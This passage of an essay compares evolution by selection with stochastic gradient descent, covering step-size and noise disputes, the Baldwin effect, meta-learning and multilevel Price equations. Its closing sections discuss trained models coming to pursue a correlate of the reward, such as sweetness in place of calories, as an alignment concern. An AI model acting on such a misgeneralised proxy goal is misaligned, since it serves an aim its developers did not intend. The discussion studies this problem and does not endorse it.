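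Each actual step is 0.1 long, twenty times the length of the average step. It takes about 200 winning mutations before the expected progress matches the typical random wandering in the same direction. Making mutations smaller doesn't reduce the total wandering over a given distance. Halving their size halves the wandering per step but quarters the average progress, so the same distance takes four times as many steps. With SGD, halving the learning rate reduces the total wandering over the same distance by about 30%. In the limit of small steps, SGD follows a smooth path, while this model of selection remains a random walk with a drift.

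The proof makes six assumptions, and none of them is entirely true of living populations:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Performance depends only on the genome | The target moves as rivals and environments change, and selection may go in circles |
| The genome is a fixed number of continuous values | There is no exact gradient, only differences between neighbouring genomes |
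| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step tilts towards the more common mutations |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Selection responds to finite differences, so curvature also affects the step |
| One parent competes with one mutant at a time | Several mutants compete at once, and the proof no longer applies |
| Genes do not mix between lineages | The model needs a different proof |

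Sourbut uses the term "biased gradient descent" for selection whose average step is tilted away from the gradient. In Frank's terms, this tilt usually belongs to the metric, as the mutation covariance does in Vanchurin's derivation. It would belong to the bias term only if mutations had a nonzero mean.

The fifth assumption can be relaxed if mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arises. Sourbut also sketches a model of a large population in which many mutations coexist and genes mix freely. Each mutation eventually spreads to everyone or dies out, and its chance of spreading rises with its effect on performance. The mutations that spread therefore add up to a noisy gradient step. This result holds only if mutations don't alter one another's effects and the population never splits into separate species.

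### How much "equivalence" claims

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to calling this result an equivalence. One reason is that the size of the step depends on the gradient in a way that varies with the selection rule, whereas gradient descent has a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient. Extending the example to steeper slopes shows the difference:

| Slope | Average step, selection rule above | Average step, fitter one always wins | Gradient ascent, η = 0.0025 |
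|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With the first rule, the average step is proportional to the slope as long as the mutants' advantages are small, so sufficiently small mutations give a constant learning rate. If the fitter competitor always wins, the average step has the same length on every slope, however small the mutations are. A constant learning rate therefore requires the probability of winning to change smoothly around zero advantage, and Sourbut's assumptions do not guarantee this.

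The noise in SGD also differs from the noise in the mutation model. Suppose half the training examples have the gradient (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). SGD with one example per step always raises both parameters or lowers both. In the mutation model, a step that raises one and lowers the other is just as likely. Sourbut answered that a more realistic model could produce such correlations, for example by exposing each generation to a different environment.

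Nostalgebraist also argued that it is not surprising that the average step follows the gradient, because nothing else in the model distinguishes one direction from another. If following the gradient in this loose sense were enough for equivalence, nearly all optimizers that do not compute curvature would be equivalent to one another.

Sourbut accepted that the proof did not match SGD's step sizes or noise, but considered these details minor. Sourbut thought that the result places selection in a broad family of stochastic gradient methods that includes momentum and Adam, and that using the name SGD without qualification may mislead. Sourbut guessed, without much confidence, that the differences between SGD, momentum and Adam do not matter to the conclusions people want to draw from evolution.

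nostalgebraist thought the answer depended on the conclusion being drawn. Adam trains many networks much faster than SGD and finds solutions with different characteristics, and researchers keep inventing optimizers because these differences matter. This seems right. The choice of optimizer hardly affects whether training can produce a system that relies on a correlate of what was rewarded, but it can affect which correlate. In the earlier experiment, for example, networks trained with SGD and Muon relied to different degrees on a pixel that revealed the correct answer.

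A stricter correspondence is possible, but it makes the differences between optimizers more important. Grimmer, who calls the FMB law "taxonomic rather than generative", asks when an optimizer is a faithful simulation of an asexual population. In the simplest case, the learning rate is the variance σ² of the lineage that the simulation follows. If mutation adds variance μ² per generation, the random drift in each parameter must have variance

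wₜ² = μ² − (σ²ₜ₊₁ − σ²ₜ)

With μ² = 0.0001 and a learning rate that falls from 0.0100 to 0.0098, the drift must have a variance of 0.0003. Most training runs lower the learning rate, and those that do so without adding this noise do not satisfy the formula. Minibatch sampling would not supply the noise, since it corresponds more naturally to a change of environment between generations.

Another problem with Adam is that its momentum adds movement that a population's variance does not produce. Grimmer's modified version instead stretches the population in the direction of past movement, so that selection acts more strongly in that direction. By this standard, SGD with the right added noise simulates evolution, but ordinary Adam does not.

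### A learner inside a learner

Even an exact match between selection and SGD would not answer the critics, who doubt that evolution is the right process to compare with training. Frank applies the law at two levels to describe learning within an evolving population. An outer process passes parameters between generations, and an inner process changes them during each individual's lifetime.

In the first of his two cases, offspring inherit only the starting point. If an individual starts at θ and learning moves it by Δ_τθ, its fitness depends on

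U(θ + Δ_τθ)

but it passes on θ. The ordinary FMB law still applies to the outer process. The force is now the slope of performance after learning with respect to the parameters before learning.

Frank's example simplifies a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. A genotype is a string of 20 bits. One target string has high fitness and all the others have the same low fitness. There are 2²⁰ strings, so a random one has about a one in a million chance of matching the target. Until one does, every individual is equally fit, so there is no fitness gradient for selection to act on.

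Now let each individual try random changes to its bits during its lifetime. It gains fitness if any trial hits the target, but its offspring inherit the original string. To put numbers on this, suppose that an individual has 1,000 trials, each starting from the inherited string and flipping each bit with probability ¼:

| Wrong bits at birth | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
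| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

A single isolated peak has become a slope, because correcting one bit far from the target roughly triples the chance of success. Selection can therefore favour strings that are merely close. About one random string in 1,100 finds the target, so the first success is no easier to reach than with about a thousand random guesses per individual. The advantage comes afterwards, when the successful individual passes on a string that is already close, which selection can then improve bit by bit.

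Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution. Learning does not always speed up evolution. With a million trials instead of 1,000, individuals with five wrong bits would almost always succeed, so selection would hardly favor individuals with none. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolving chess programs, cites earlier work in which learning could speed up or slow evolution, depending on how stable the environment was. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) notes that most computer studies of the effect use simple bit strings, well-mixed populations and targets that change slowly or not at all.

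Single networks can use the same arrangement. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an inner loop trains a network on a task for several gradient steps. The outer loop then discards the trained weights and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of training will end better. Suppose performance is −½(θ − 4)² and the network starts at 0. One inner step with a learning rate of 0.5 takes it to 2. The slope of performance at the starting point is 4, but the slope of the final performance with respect to the starting point is only 1. With an outer learning rate of 0.1, the next round therefore starts at 0.1. If the inner learning rate were 1, the network would reach 4 from any starting point, so the outer force would be zero.

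### When learning is inherited

In Frank's second case, the learner passes on what it has learned, so the next round in this example would start at 2. He describes this case by dividing a population into groups and applying the Price equation to both levels:

Δθ̄ = M₁f₁ + b₁ + E(M₂f₂ + b₂)

The subscript 1 marks terms for differences between groups, the subscript 2 marks terms for changes within a group, and E averages over groups.

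Suppose two groups of equal size differ in how helpful their members are. In the first group, half the members have helpfulness 1 and fitness 0.9, and half have helpfulness 2 and fitness 0.7. In the second, half have helpfulness 2 and fitness 1.3, and half have helpfulness 3 and fitness 1.1. The more helpful members of each group have lower fitness, but the more helpful group has higher average fitness. The difference between groups contributes 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.10, and selection within groups contributes 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. Mean helpfulness therefore rises from 2 to 2.05.

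In machine learning, Frank interprets the inner steps of an optimizer as change within a group. One of his examples is the look-ahead optimizer, which runs SGD or Adam for several steps and then moves a stored set of weights partway towards the result. He compares this move to selection between groups. But a single set of weights is only one group, so M₁ again has to come from something other than a population.

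Adding a level can also change which term represents learning. When members of a population inherit learned parameters, learning belongs to the bias term in a one-level description, because it changes the values that individuals pass on. In the two-level description, the same learning can appear as M₂f₂, a metric times a force. This is another case of the non-uniqueness described earlier. It matters here because the dispute is about which level of a hierarchy corresponds to AI training.

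### Two readings of AI training

A language model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights (in-context learning). In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares this adaptation to learning and the training of the weights to evolution. He points out that, under a few assumptions, evolution's limiting behaviour is gradient descent, and that backpropagation computes the update far more efficiently. He considers the analogy imperfect and expects something better to replace it.

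The critics of the evolution argument put training one level lower. Both arrangements fit Frank's first case:

| | Training as evolution | Training as lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Gradient updates to the weights | Engineers' changes to the architecture, data and training method |
| Inner process | Adaptation to a prompt | Gradient updates to the weights |
| What the next round inherits | The weights | The design |
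| What disappears | What the model picked up from the prompt | The trained weights, if the next model starts from scratch |

If engineers instead start the next model from the old weights, the right-hand column is an example of Frank's second case. The law describes all these arrangements equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

The choice between them depends on causal details. Selection acts on genes through a long chain that includes development, learning and the environment, while gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Critics conclude that developers can shape an AI's motives more precisely than evolution shaped ours. However, developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements, which adds a link to the chain. How much this weakens their control depends on the training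 method.

The lifetime reading doesn't remove the original worry either, because learning from a reward can also produce surprising preferences when circumstances change. Suppose someone had designed the human brain for life on the savannah and built in a reward for sweetness. The reward would have led people to good food there, but the designer might not have foreseen ice cream or artificial sweeteners.

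Experiments can separate the effects of selection among networks from those of learning within each network, which the equation cannot do. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* combined the two processes. A reviewer proposed a control that trains one network briefly, adds random noise and repeats, with no selection. Comparing the results would show how much of the effect came from selection and how much from chaining together short periods of SGD. *Neuroevolution Arena* also cautions that its own design, which assigns some layers to evolution and others to learning, does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

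### What carries over to trained systems

Some conclusions about small steps transfer from evolution to AI training. Both selection and gradient descent have the side effects on linked properties described earlier, and in both, the force produces no movement in a direction where the metric is zero. The size of the side effects depends on the metric, so an estimate from a population needs adjusting before it applies to Adam.

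The terms of the equation don't determine a model's goal, as two simple models show. One decides how much to eat by multiplying a parameter θ by a food's sweetness, and the other multiplies θ by its calories. In training, every food has one unit of each, and the correct answer is 1. Both start at θ = 0 and use the same optimizer. Their training losses are the same function of θ, so the force, metric, bias and noise are identical at every step, and both end at θ = 1. Given an artificial sweetener with one unit of sweetness and no calories, the first model answers 1 and the second answers 0.

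So even a complete record of the law's terms would not be enough to tell whether a model had come to follow sweetness or calories. That depends on how the model uses its parameters, which is part of its architecture. In a network that could follow either property, it would also depend on the starting weights, the optimizer and whether the training data ever separated the two.

Human evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that pursue another, and one example is enough to establish the possibility. That conclusion needs no mathematical support, and Sourbut never thought it did. Sourbut treats evolution as a reasonable starting point for broad questions where specific evidence about neural networks is missing, but expects such evidence to override the analogy quite easily when the two conflict. For the two eating models, that evidence would come from testing them on a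 food that is sweet but has no calories.
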